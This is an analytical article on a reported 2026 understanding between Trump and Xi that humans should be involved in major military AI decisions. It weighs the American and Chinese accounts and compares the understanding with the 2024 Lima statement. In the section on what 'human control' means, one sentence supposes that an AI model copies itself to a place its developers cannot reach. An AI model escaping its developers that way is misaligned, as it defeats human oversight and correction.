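# The Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions (November 2026)

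## The Shenzhen meeting and the US–China talks on AI before it

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, back from the trip, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on the principle that humans should always take part in military decisions and that artificial intelligence (AI) should not act on its own in major military actions. Bessent counted this among the major achievements of Trump's tour of Asia, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the understanding comes from that interview.

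Governments usually report such meetings in a readout, a published summary of the leaders' conversation. Each side writes its own and chooses what to include, so two readouts of one meeting can differ a good deal. In a joint statement, both sides settle the wording together. Bessent described on television what the two presidents had agreed, rather than in a readout or joint statement, and anyone trying to work out what they committed to has to start from his remarks.

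### Kinds of military AI

Military AI is any AI that armed forces use, including for managing supplies, maintaining equipment and analyzing intelligence. Arguments about human control mostly concern decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and command systems, and people play a different role in each.

A decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action to a person, who decides. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US armed forces, puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map, marks objects that may be targets and helps staff match a weapon to each. An officer still gives the order, but may know the battlefield largely through what the software has picked out.

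An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Harpy, an Israeli explosive drone that China bought in the 1990s, flies to an area, circles until its sensor picks up an enemy radar, and dives into it. People choose the area and the type of target before launch, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. The Harpy needs nothing like a modern AI model, so a weapon can be autonomous without being very intelligent.

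Command systems move information and orders between sensors, headquarters and units. The Pentagon's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme aims to connect the sensors and forces of all the US services in one network, with software that sorts incoming data and sends it to whoever can act on it. Such software can affect what commanders learn, and how quickly, even if it doesn't fire weapons or propose targets.

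Bessent did not say which of these he had in mind.

### How AI entered the leaders' talks

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. A month later Bessent told CNBC that the two might meet up to four times in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). Both sides were then trying to preserve a fragile trade truce.

AI came up at the first of the 2026 meetings, in Beijing in May. On the sidelines on 14 May, Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, and that the United States could hold the talks because it was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). At the summit, the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Biden administration officials had already met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Renewed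 US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that former officials thought resuming the talks would serve American interests by giving Washington some insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

Over the summer, AI was one of many topics in US–China talks. On 25 August, Beijing hosted a "Track 1.5" dialogue, which brings together officials and people outside government. The participants called for cooperation on AI, which they listed between healthcare and food security, according to China.org.cn's *China, US hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026).

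The more concrete work took place in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The meeting was about trade, but the Chinese state agency Xinhua added in one line at the end of its account, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), that the teams had also discussed AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side had a specific proposal, an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua named no defence official among the participants. The AI talks thus grew out of an economic channel run by the Treasury, which probably explains why a Treasury Secretary announced an understanding about armed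 forces two months later.

### The September agreement

For about a day, the Washington summit seemed to have produced no formal result on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before they met. Then, late on Friday 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

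In it the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two governments would discuss what the technology could offer and what dangers it posed. They were to hold the next exchange by November 2026. The two countries would also set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a report from the South Korean news agency Yonhap, quotes these passages. The word "next" implies that an exchange had already happened, presumably the New York talks.

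Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability. He had complained about the word "AI" on social media, and he argued that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". He said his own term was "much more accurate" and would go into all US documents. He used it in his address to the United Nations in September. On the White House website, a menu item that read "Lead the World in AI" on the page of the September fact sheet read "Lead the World in SI" by the time of the Shenzhen summit, though the same menu still had a link to AI.Gov.

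The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government's text does not use it. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its own version on Saturday 26 September, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The sentences match almost word for word, except that the Chinese version has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and puts the next exchange "in November" rather than "by November". Xi may have agreed to the term only for conversation with Trump, or the White House may have reported a polite response as an agreement. Either way, two months before Shenzhen, the US side had already reported Xi's agreement to something that the Chinese government's wording did not reflect. The substance of the Dialogue and the channel is better supported, since both governments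 put it in writing.

Few details were available about the incident channel, which commentators compared to the Cold War "red telephone", the emergency link between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Stan likewise found no definition of an incident in the fact sheet. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the channel's staffing and the procedure after an alert were still not public. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent was then still describing the channel as something the two countries were establishing.

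The passages on AI in both texts cover risks, benefits and incidents, but do not mention weapons or armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. This was a separate item about how the two militaries would reach each other in an emergency. On the public record, the governments had not yet addressed how their militaries might use AI.

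Washington also set limits on what the Dialogue could become. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new "guardrails" on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China's public tone was warmer. By 28 September, it was calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

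### Whether the Dialogue met in November

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the new Dialogue. He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

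That last phrase is the closest public precursor to what Bessent announced ten days later, but it is much weaker. In the earlier remark, Bessent was talking about exchanging good practice on AI as a whole and did not mention armed forces. The public record does not show whether the military version took shape in the last days before the summit or at the summit itself, or whether officials had already been preparing it without saying so.

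It is also unclear whether the Dialogue held the exchange due by November. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Bessent mentioned no separate session and named no delegates in the CNBC interview, as reported by Reuters. Yonhap had suggested in September that the "next exchange" meant the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, in which case the presidents met the deadline. Officials may instead have held a session that neither government publicised, or the exchange may have been delayed. Without a list of participants or an agenda, there is too little evidence to attribute the Shenzhen understanding to the Dialogue.

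The only confirmed meeting between US and Chinese military officers that week took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, under the two militaries' maritime security consultation mechanism. The officers reviewed the rules for safe encounters between ships and aircraft and agreed on an agenda for a 2027 meeting. The Chinese defence ministry's summary, in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026), does not mention AI. This is only weak evidence that the officers did not discuss it, since a short summary can leave things out. But the talks took place as the presidents reportedly agreed on a rule for military AI that these officers would have to carry out, and the published agenda covered ships and aircraft.

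### The day in Shenzhen

Trump began with a one-on-one meeting with Xi before the afternoon's main event. In the part reporters heard, Trump praised their friendship and their shared interest in moving oil through the Strait of Hormuz, and told Xi he would be asking for more "for our farmers"; Xi said relations had been "generally stable and improved" under Trump (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026). Trump also added a separate meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin, their first talks since Alaska in 2025.

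The three men then met at Kylin Villa, a lakeside residence, for what press reports called an unprecedented summit. They issued a joint declaration with four numbered points. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, and the title of the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) lists the countries in reverse order. The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations and planned to raise the production and supply of refined petroleum products. They insisted on the immunity of state officials and warned the International Criminal Court, which has a warrant out for Putin, not to abuse its jurisdiction. Finally, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

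AI does not appear in Xinhua's text, under that name or as "super intelligence". The nuclear point would have been a natural place for it, since Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the three leaders did not repeat that statement. They also set no timetable for the nuclear dialogue, and Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

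The one jointly worded document from the day does not support the Shenzhen understanding. It does not contradict it either, because Bessent attributed the agreement to Trump and Xi alone, and they presumably reached it in their bilateral meeting. By Bessent's account, Russia, a major military power with its own interest in autonomous weapons, is not a party to it. Trump did say that day that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were a good thing, which is consistent with Bessent's account but much vaguer.

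Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. Bessent said before Shenzhen that American and Chinese leaders had never met in person so often in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Decisions on tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce already appear to be on hold until Miami, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. The summit is also the two presidents' next planned chance to put their words on military AI in writing.

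## What Bessent and Trump said was agreed

The American accounts of what the presidents agreed about AI come from Bessent and Trump. Bessent spoke once, on television, and described a rule about military force. Trump spoke several times over about two days, and his quoted remarks are about guardrails and regulation in general.

### Bessent on CNBC

Bessent gave his interview on Friday 20 November, after returning from China. In the quotations that Reuters published and AsiaOne reprinted, he put the agreement in three ways:

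1. "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
2. "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
3. "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first two come from a single sentence, in which he called it "very important" that Trump and Xi had agreed on this. He used the third while explaining why competition over AI would not affect the understanding. He first referred to "any" military decisions, then only to "major" actions and operations. He may have meant nothing by the change, since people restate things loosely on air, but it leaves unclear which decisions the rule covers.

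These words reached the public mainly through one Reuters story, by David Lawder and Doina Chiacu. An earlier copy of the story on the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 has "SI make makes" where the later one in AsiaOne has "SI makes". Either Bessent corrected himself mid-sentence or someone mistyped, but the meaning is the same.

A more important difference is between Bessent's words and the reporters' summary of them. The story opens by reporting an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that *use* AI, but Bessent spoke of decisions that SI *makes*. A commander who reads an AI-written intelligence report before ordering a strike has used AI, but the software has not made the decision. The reporters' summary is broader than the quotation, and only the quotation can be taken as Bessent's account.

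Reuters also wrote that the agreement required human involvement "and other safeguards", without listing any. The simplest explanation is that the reporters counted the limit on autonomy as a separate safeguard, but Bessent may have mentioned another that they did not quote. There is no public description of any additional safeguard, so the phrase alone does not show that more were agreed.

Bessent introduced his last formulation with the words "when it says that both sides agree", which may refer to a written text, such as a private summary of the meeting or a set of talking points. It could equally be a slip of speech, and it is weak evidence for a text that neither government has published.

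Bessent presented himself as knowing what the presidents had discussed. He told CNBC that a spying controversy involving the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia had not come up in their bilateral meeting. On trade, which is much closer to his job, he mentioned a "robust discussion" but gave no specifics. The rule on military AI was the most specific result he reported from the meeting, although it was well outside a Treasury Secretary's usual business.

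Bessent also had a reason to play up an agreement with Xi on military AI, because the administration had few other achievements to show from the Asia trip. Reuters, in a report carried by The Korea Times, wrote that the trip "produced few tangible victories", and analysts told the agency that Trump had gone to Shenzhen hoping to bolster his standing after Republicans lost control of Congress that month. Bessent may have made a loose exchange sound firmer than it was, though this is no reason to think he invented it.

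### Trump before he met Xi

Two months earlier, Trump had opposed any such arrangement. On 24 September, ahead of his Washington summit with Xi, he said that SI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Associated Press, in Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Around the same time, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

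Trump's first known remarks on AI from Shenzhen in November were in a live Fox News interview. The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), released on 19 November, dates the broadcast to "last night". The evening of 18 November in Washington was the morning of 19 November in Shenzhen, which is 13 hours ahead, so the interview almost certainly came before the meeting with Xi. His remarks on AI in it can show what he wanted from the meeting, but not what Xi agreed to.

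Before meeting Xi, Trump told the APEC gathering on 19 November that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, but that the technology's harmful aspects needed careful management. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) summarises these remarks from the news agency AFP. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also reports that he opposed global regulation that could control AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him in harsher terms: "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI", followed by "Frankly, I won't allow that."

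Trump's APEC speech is only weak evidence against Bessent's account. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) said that the two leaders had set out contrasting approaches "at talks in Shenzhen", with Xi calling for human control of the technology, so the speech can be read as Trump's answer to Xi. But Trump was speaking to all the APEC economies, and he was rejecting global rules. He could do that and still accept a limited understanding between two countries, especially one that creates no regulator and does not bind American companies.

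### Trump after he met Xi

After the Shenzhen meetings, Trump told NBC that the summit had been "a 12" on a scale of zero to ten, according to a Reuters report cited by The Korea Times. Reuters also reported that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

In a fuller version of Trump's NBC remarks on AI, carried by BigGo Finance, he says that he and Xi talked about SI and that "we both have a strong interest". He adds, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", but says that "we didn't get into the definition".

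These quotations may not be Trump's exact English. The article converts its dollar figures into yen and refers to a "US-China Trade Council" where Reuters has "Board of Trade". Both details suggest that someone translated the article from Japanese, putting Trump's words back into English. Reuters' version supports the general sense of the quotations, but the word "minimum" comes only from the aggregator.

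It is also unclear what the leaders left undefined. According to the body of the article, they did not define "minimum", which would mean they liked the idea of basic guardrails but did not discuss what those would be. According to the summary at the top, the undefined term was superintelligence, which would mean they never settled what technology they were talking about. That is easy to believe, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The article also reports that the leaders agreed to *establish* guardrails, but in the quotation Trump says only that having them would be good.

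Trump told Fox News on 19 November that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to News Made Clear's summary of a Reuters report. The Dutch news agency ANP reported much the same remark in *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* ("Trump says Xi and he are aiming for moderate AI rules"), published on Nieuws.nl (2026).

This was probably a second interview. ANP published its story shortly after 7 p.m. on Thursday in Washington, most of a day after the live broadcast, and news agencies usually report a president's remarks sooner. The date alone doesn't confirm this, because the live interview was also on 19 November, Shenzhen time. If the remark came from the morning broadcast, Trump was describing Xi's support for regulation before they met that day, so the remark would show little about what they agreed.

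In the same period Trump sounded more open to rules at home. Asked about working with Democrats on AI regulation, he said he would not veto reasonable safeguards, but he objected to measures that he said would destroy trillions of dollars in value. News Made Clear attributes this to the market news service Newsquawk. The word "reasonable" came up in both the domestic and the Chinese context, and Trump reportedly did not explain in either case what would qualify.

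### The news conference of 20 November

The news conference Trump had announced for noon on Friday took place at the White House, with Secretary of State Marco Rubio present. In *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin*, Ordoñez (2026) of the US public broadcaster NPR noted that Trump had not formally taken questions in China, although presidents are usually expected to do so at the end of a foreign trip. This was the press corps' first formal opportunity to question him about the meeting. He spoke at length and took reporters' questions, according to PBS News' *What Trump addressed during his lengthy White House news conference* (2026).

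CBS News' live coverage, *Trump holds White House news conference after meeting Xi and Putin* (2026), has an entry headed "Trump says he and Xi agreed to 'joint guardrails' on AI". The entry describes Trump as staunchly opposed to domestic restrictions on the technology. "Joint" goes further than the NBC remark because it suggests that the two governments would adopt something together rather than each write its own guardrails. But Trump also tends to choose words for effect, so this one adjective is weak evidence that they agreed to do so.

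CBS News separately reported Trump as saying that he, Xi and Putin had discussed the "responsibility" of being the world's three largest nuclear powers at their three-way meeting. The entry does not link this remark to AI.

Reporters may have had little chance to ask Trump about Bessent's rule. CBS News posted its AI entry at roughly 12:40 p.m., and copies of Reuters' story on Bessent, including the one in Military Times, appeared shortly after 12:50 p.m. Some people in the room would have seen the CNBC interview, but the claim had not yet spread widely.

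In the available quotations from these occasions, Trump does not mention the military use of AI. If he did mention it, it was most likely at the news conference, because that was long and covered many other subjects. The available evidence for the military part of the understanding comes from Bessent.

### Official confirmation

No known statement from the White House, the State Department or the Pentagon confirms Bessent's rule. The White House release of 19 November promotes the Fox interview from before the meeting, so it does not confirm the rule either. After the September summit, by contrast, the White House included the Dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet within about a day.

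Bessent is a cabinet secretary, so his description of the meeting carries weight even without a press release. But the Treasury does not command forces or buy weapons. If the two presidents agreed on a rule about launching military operations, the Pentagon would have to apply it. The Pentagon has said nothing, so it is unclear whether anyone there has received an instruction to do so.

### Whether both accounts can be accurate

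Trump's and Bessent's accounts can both be accurate. A guardrail is a limit on what AI may do, and a rule that a person must take part before a major military operation begins is a very minimal one. Trump may have been referring to guardrails in general and Bessent to this one in particular. That would also fit their habits, since Trump rarely discusses the content of AI policy and Bessent had been leading the talks with China.

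Trump's reported remark about the definition may conflict with Bessent's account. If Trump meant that he and Xi had not discussed what the minimum guardrails were, it is odd that Bessent reported a specific guardrail from the same meeting. The presidents might have dealt with military decisions separately, and Trump might have been thinking only of civilian AI when he spoke to NBC. If he meant that they had not defined SI, the two accounts are consistent, but the rule then applies to an undefined technology. The quotation may have been retranslated, so its wording is not enough to establish which he meant.

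The presidents may instead have agreed on something vaguer, which Bessent then made more specific. According to the Chinese government, Xi spoke in the meeting about keeping AI under human control. Trump could have agreed, and an American official could then have described the exchange in military terms. Bessent was already thinking along these lines in his New York speech ten days earlier. However, he attributed the rule to both presidents by name and returned to it when the conversation turned to competition. That sounds more like a prepared point than an improvised one, though prepared points can also be more exact than the conversations they summarise.

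The September statements are a reason to be cautious about American descriptions of Xi's views. Trump said then that China shared his wish to leave AI alone, but in November he said that Xi shared his support for regulation. Xi may have changed his mind, or Trump may have assumed on one or both occasions that Xi agreed with whatever Trump then favoured. The White House had also reported that Xi accepted the term "super intelligence", which the Chinese text did not use. On CNBC, Bessent was also reporting a spoken agreement by Xi without a Chinese text to support it.

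Trump and Xi probably expressed agreement that people should stay in charge of AI, and it is fairly likely that they applied this to military force. It is much less certain that they settled on the limits in Bessent's wording, such as the restriction to "major" operations. Trump's remarks support the broad idea of guardrails but add nothing about those details.

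## What Xi and the Chinese government said

Xinhua published the Chinese readout of the meeting on the afternoon of 19 November, the day before Bessent's interview, so it was not a response to what he said. According to Xinhua, Xi asked for human control of AI in general and did not mention armed forces.

### The readout of 19 November

The English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi proposes that the two countries strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua does not report that Trump agreed or said anything about AI.

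Xinhua did report one agreement, to "map out an action plan" for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi and Trump adopted the phrase in May as a label for the whole relationship, including trade, although in arms control "strategic stability" usually means that no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. Neither government has published the plan's contents. The plan may cover AI, but Xinhua did not link the two.

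The Chinese text is longer and includes a remark by Trump about AI that Xinhua's editors cut from the English version. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Yang and Wang (2026) reported for Xinhua that Trump wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua evidently drops things that the leaders said about AI, so an omission from a readout is weak evidence that something was not said. But the remark does little to support Bessent's account. Trump listed super intelligence with farm products and energy, which sounds like commerce, and even in the Chinese text he does not respond to Xi's point about human control.

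The Chinese text also names four officials who attended with Xi: Cai Qi, who runs the Communist Party's central office; Foreign Minister Wang Yi; Vice-Premier He Lifeng; and Huang Kunming, the party chief of Guangdong province. None of them is a defence official, although the list ends with "and others". Defence Minister Dong Jun was visiting Italy and Britain from 15 to 21 November, according to the Chinese defence ministry's briefing transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026). The lack of a named defence official is weak evidence against a military understanding, because Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the Chinese armed forces, and could commit them without Dong present.

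### Xi's appeals before Shenzhen

Xi had been using this sentence for months. On 17 July he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech on global AI governance. CCTV News' *时政新闻眼丨人工智能如何发展治理，习近平在这场大会上给出“中国答案”* (2026) quotes him calling on countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, in the same Chinese words as the November readout. In the next sentence he urged countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, a standard Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions.

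Xi repeated the appeal at the White House on 24 September. Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) ("AI should stay under human control") reported him as saying that the world's two largest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"), reported him as saying that the two countries should each play to their strengths rather than guard against each other. He proposed that they continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that people keep control of "AI technology". Trump replied, according to Xinhua, that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. The readout does not mention weapons either.

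In the days before Shenzhen, Chinese officials said little about AI safety in public. Ambassador Xie Feng spoke at the same New York dinner as Bessent on 10 November. According to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' in talks with China during APEC"), Xie talked about carrying out the presidents' consensus and widening cooperation in trade, science and culture. The report included remarks on AI only from Bessent, who said the American side would make the subject a priority in Shenzhen.

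On 16 November a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning whether an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the summit. She answered that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles, according to Zeng (2026), *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* ("Foreign Ministry: the two sides are in communication about the leaders' meeting"). So shortly before the meeting, Beijing's public concern was access to the technology, and Chinese diplomats gave no sign of preparing a rule on military AI.

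### What "human control" means in Chinese documents

The phrase goes back at least to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in October 2023 at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road overseas infrastructure programme. The Initiative, a short list of principles, asks organisations that develop AI to make their systems easier to explain and predict, improve the accuracy of their data, ensure AI always remains under human control, and build technology that others can audit, supervise and trace.

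No Chinese text in this series formally defines human control, but the surrounding demands in the Initiative show roughly what it means. The Initiative makes developers responsible for maintaining control. A system is under control if the people responsible for it can understand and predict what it does, and can trace the cause when something goes wrong. The underlying fear is that a capable system will escape the control of the people who made it.

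In a different passage, the Initiative asks countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. It does not require a person to approve an attack. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published at the 2025 conference in Shanghai, is largely civilian and covers topics such as computing infrastructure, data, technical standards and risk assessment. The action plan that China released alongside Xi's speech this July has eight parts and is about international cooperation, closing the digital divide and sustainable development, according to CCTV News.

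Humans can control a technology without controlling each use of force. The Harpy does exactly what its designers intended, and they understand it and can predict its behavior. It is therefore under human control in the sense of the 2023 Initiative, although no person approves the particular radar it destroys. Humans could also approve every use of force and still lose control of an AI. For example, a general staff could require an officer's signature for every strike while a model in a civilian laboratory copied itself somewhere its developers could not reach.

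Chinese officials have a military version of the phrase. On 11 March, Jiang Bin, a Defence Ministry spokesman, was asked about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He said that people must have primacy in military uses of AI and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). On 24 September, the day Xi was at the White House, a reporter asked Jiang about the American military's wide use of AI in its operations. He gave a similar answer, calling for weapon systems to remain "always under human control" and within international rules, according to Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026) ("Defence Ministry: military uses of AI should be human-led").

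The wording is almost the same as Xi's, with "weapon systems" in place of "AI". The two ideas overlap in Chinese usage, since Jiang said in March that weapons should stay under human control because of the danger of technology running out of control. Still, in its account of Shenzhen, Beijing published the general sentence about AI rather than the one about weapons, which it had used twice that year.

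### How Xi's sentence compares with Bessent's

Xi's sentence is broader than the rule Bessent described. It covers civilian as well as military AI, and it is not limited to "major" operations. Xi also called for human control, while Bessent spoke only of human involvement. A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for example by approving a recommendation with no time to check it.

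But Xi's sentence is also much less specific. It doesn't specify which decisions a person must make or which actions a machine must not take, so a government could accept it without changing how its forces operate. Bessent's version at least provides a test, which is whether a person took part before the operation began.

Xi could have said everything Xinhua attributes to him without accepting the rule Bessent described. The principle that AI must *always* remain under human control applies during military operations too, but it implies Bessent's rule only if control means a human decision at the time. An armed force could argue that it keeps control by writing the conditions under which a system may act, testing the system and keeping the power to switch it off. On that reading, it could let the system start an operation by itself and still satisfy Xi's principle, though this would break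 Bessent's rule.

### Chinese responses after 20 November

No known Chinese statement confirms or denies Bessent's claim. At the Defence Ministry's monthly press conference on 26 November, a reporter brought up the Shenzhen meeting and asked spokesman Chen Xi whether China would welcome a visit by the US defence secretary. Chen replied that relations between the two militaries were stable and that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the presidents' "important consensus". He did not mention AI in that answer. *国防部新闻发言人就近期涉军问题发布消息并答记者问* ("Defence Ministry spokesman releases information and answers questions on recent military matters"), a summary of the briefing by Xinhua's reporter Wang (2026), does not mention AI either.

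"Important consensus" is a stock phrase and not evidence of anything new from Shenzhen, although the consensus could in principle include a rule on military AI. Chen had used nearly the same words on 13 November, before the presidents met, to describe talks between the two militaries in Washington on 2 and 3 November about preventing crises and communicating during them. The Chinese Ministry of National Defense's account of those talks, *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026), does not mention AI either.

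The Foreign Ministry is not known to have commented either, though it takes questions every working day and may have answered one on the subject that drew little attention.

If the Chinese government thought Bessent had overstated things, it might well say nothing, as its handling of an earlier American claim suggests. In September, the White House reported that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the term, it replied that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, and that all sides could discuss the matter and "seek consensus", according to Zhao (2026), in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* ("Foreign Ministry spokesperson answers a question on AI"). If consensus was still to be sought, Xi had presumably not agreed to the term, but the ministry avoided contradicting Trump. Xinhua's Chinese readout in November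 similarly used "super intelligence" in Trump's remarks and the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's.

### Why the two accounts differ

One explanation is that Xi accepted the rule and Beijing chose not to publish it. The rule is close to what the Defence Ministry had already said in March and September, so accepting it would have required little change in China's position. Military AI was also a plausible topic, since Chinese analysts told the South China Morning Post before the Beijing summit in May that the presidents might discuss channels for military AI risks or build on the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons. China can also be slow to make such positions public. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted that China had resisted a public declaration on AI and nuclear weapons until the Lima meeting.

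Beijing had good reasons to publish the understanding. It had spent the year criticising the American military's use of AI, and Trump had apparently just accepted the Chinese position. Xinhua was also not avoiding military subjects that day, as its *Trump stresses responsibility of U.S., China, Russia for world peace, stability* (2026) reported Trump's call for the three nuclear powers to prevent proliferation. Beijing may have wanted to avoid a public commitment that others could hold its forces to, but there is no direct evidence of this.

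Another possibility is that Xi made only his usual general appeal and Bessent turned it into a rule about military operations. This fits the Chinese text best, but it is a weaker explanation of why Bessent's version has limits, such as "major" operations, that are not in Xi's remarks. Those limits would have to come from Bessent or from American preparations for the meeting.

Another possibility is that the Americans raised the military point and Xi agreed in passing. Bessent had said beforehand that he wanted to press the Chinese on AI when they met in Shenzhen, and Xi had no reason to object to something his own Defence Ministry says. The American side could then have counted his reply as an agreement, while the Chinese side saw it as a familiar position that needed no mention. Xinhua's closing line, that the presidents also exchanged views on international and regional issues, could cover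 such an exchange. However, that line normally refers to conflicts, and the September version listed the Middle East, Ukraine and the Korean peninsula.

A brief exchange of this kind seems the most likely explanation, because it does not require that Bessent invented the military part or that Beijing hid a diplomatic success.

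## What kind of commitment it is, compared with the 2024 Biden–Xi statement

The Shenzhen understanding looks like an oral political one that only one side has described. It is very unlikely to be legally binding. The closest precedent is the statement Joe Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 about human control of nuclear weapons. That statement was not legally binding, but both governments published it.

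### The forms a commitment can take

A treaty, the most formal kind of commitment, is a written agreement that governments intend to be binding under international law. New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, set numerical limits and let each side inspect the other's bases.

Governments can also agree on a text without intending it to be legally binding, as Trump, Xi and Putin apparently did with their declaration in Shenzhen. A government that ignores such a text breaks no legal duty, but others can point out that it agreed to the text.

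Sometimes two governments publish separate readouts that agree on a point, without issuing a shared text. Neither government can easily deny the point afterwards, though each can rely on its own wording. The 2024 Lima statement took this form.

An oral understanding that only one side reports is weaker still. The other government can later reject it, narrow it or forget it without contradicting anything it has published. So far, only one side has reported the Shenzhen understanding. Xi's published appeal for human control of AI does not confirm it, because the appeal does not mention military operations.

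The form of the Shenzhen understanding would make it hard to show that either government had broken it, though a more formal commitment would not necessarily be better kept.

### Whether it could bind either country in law

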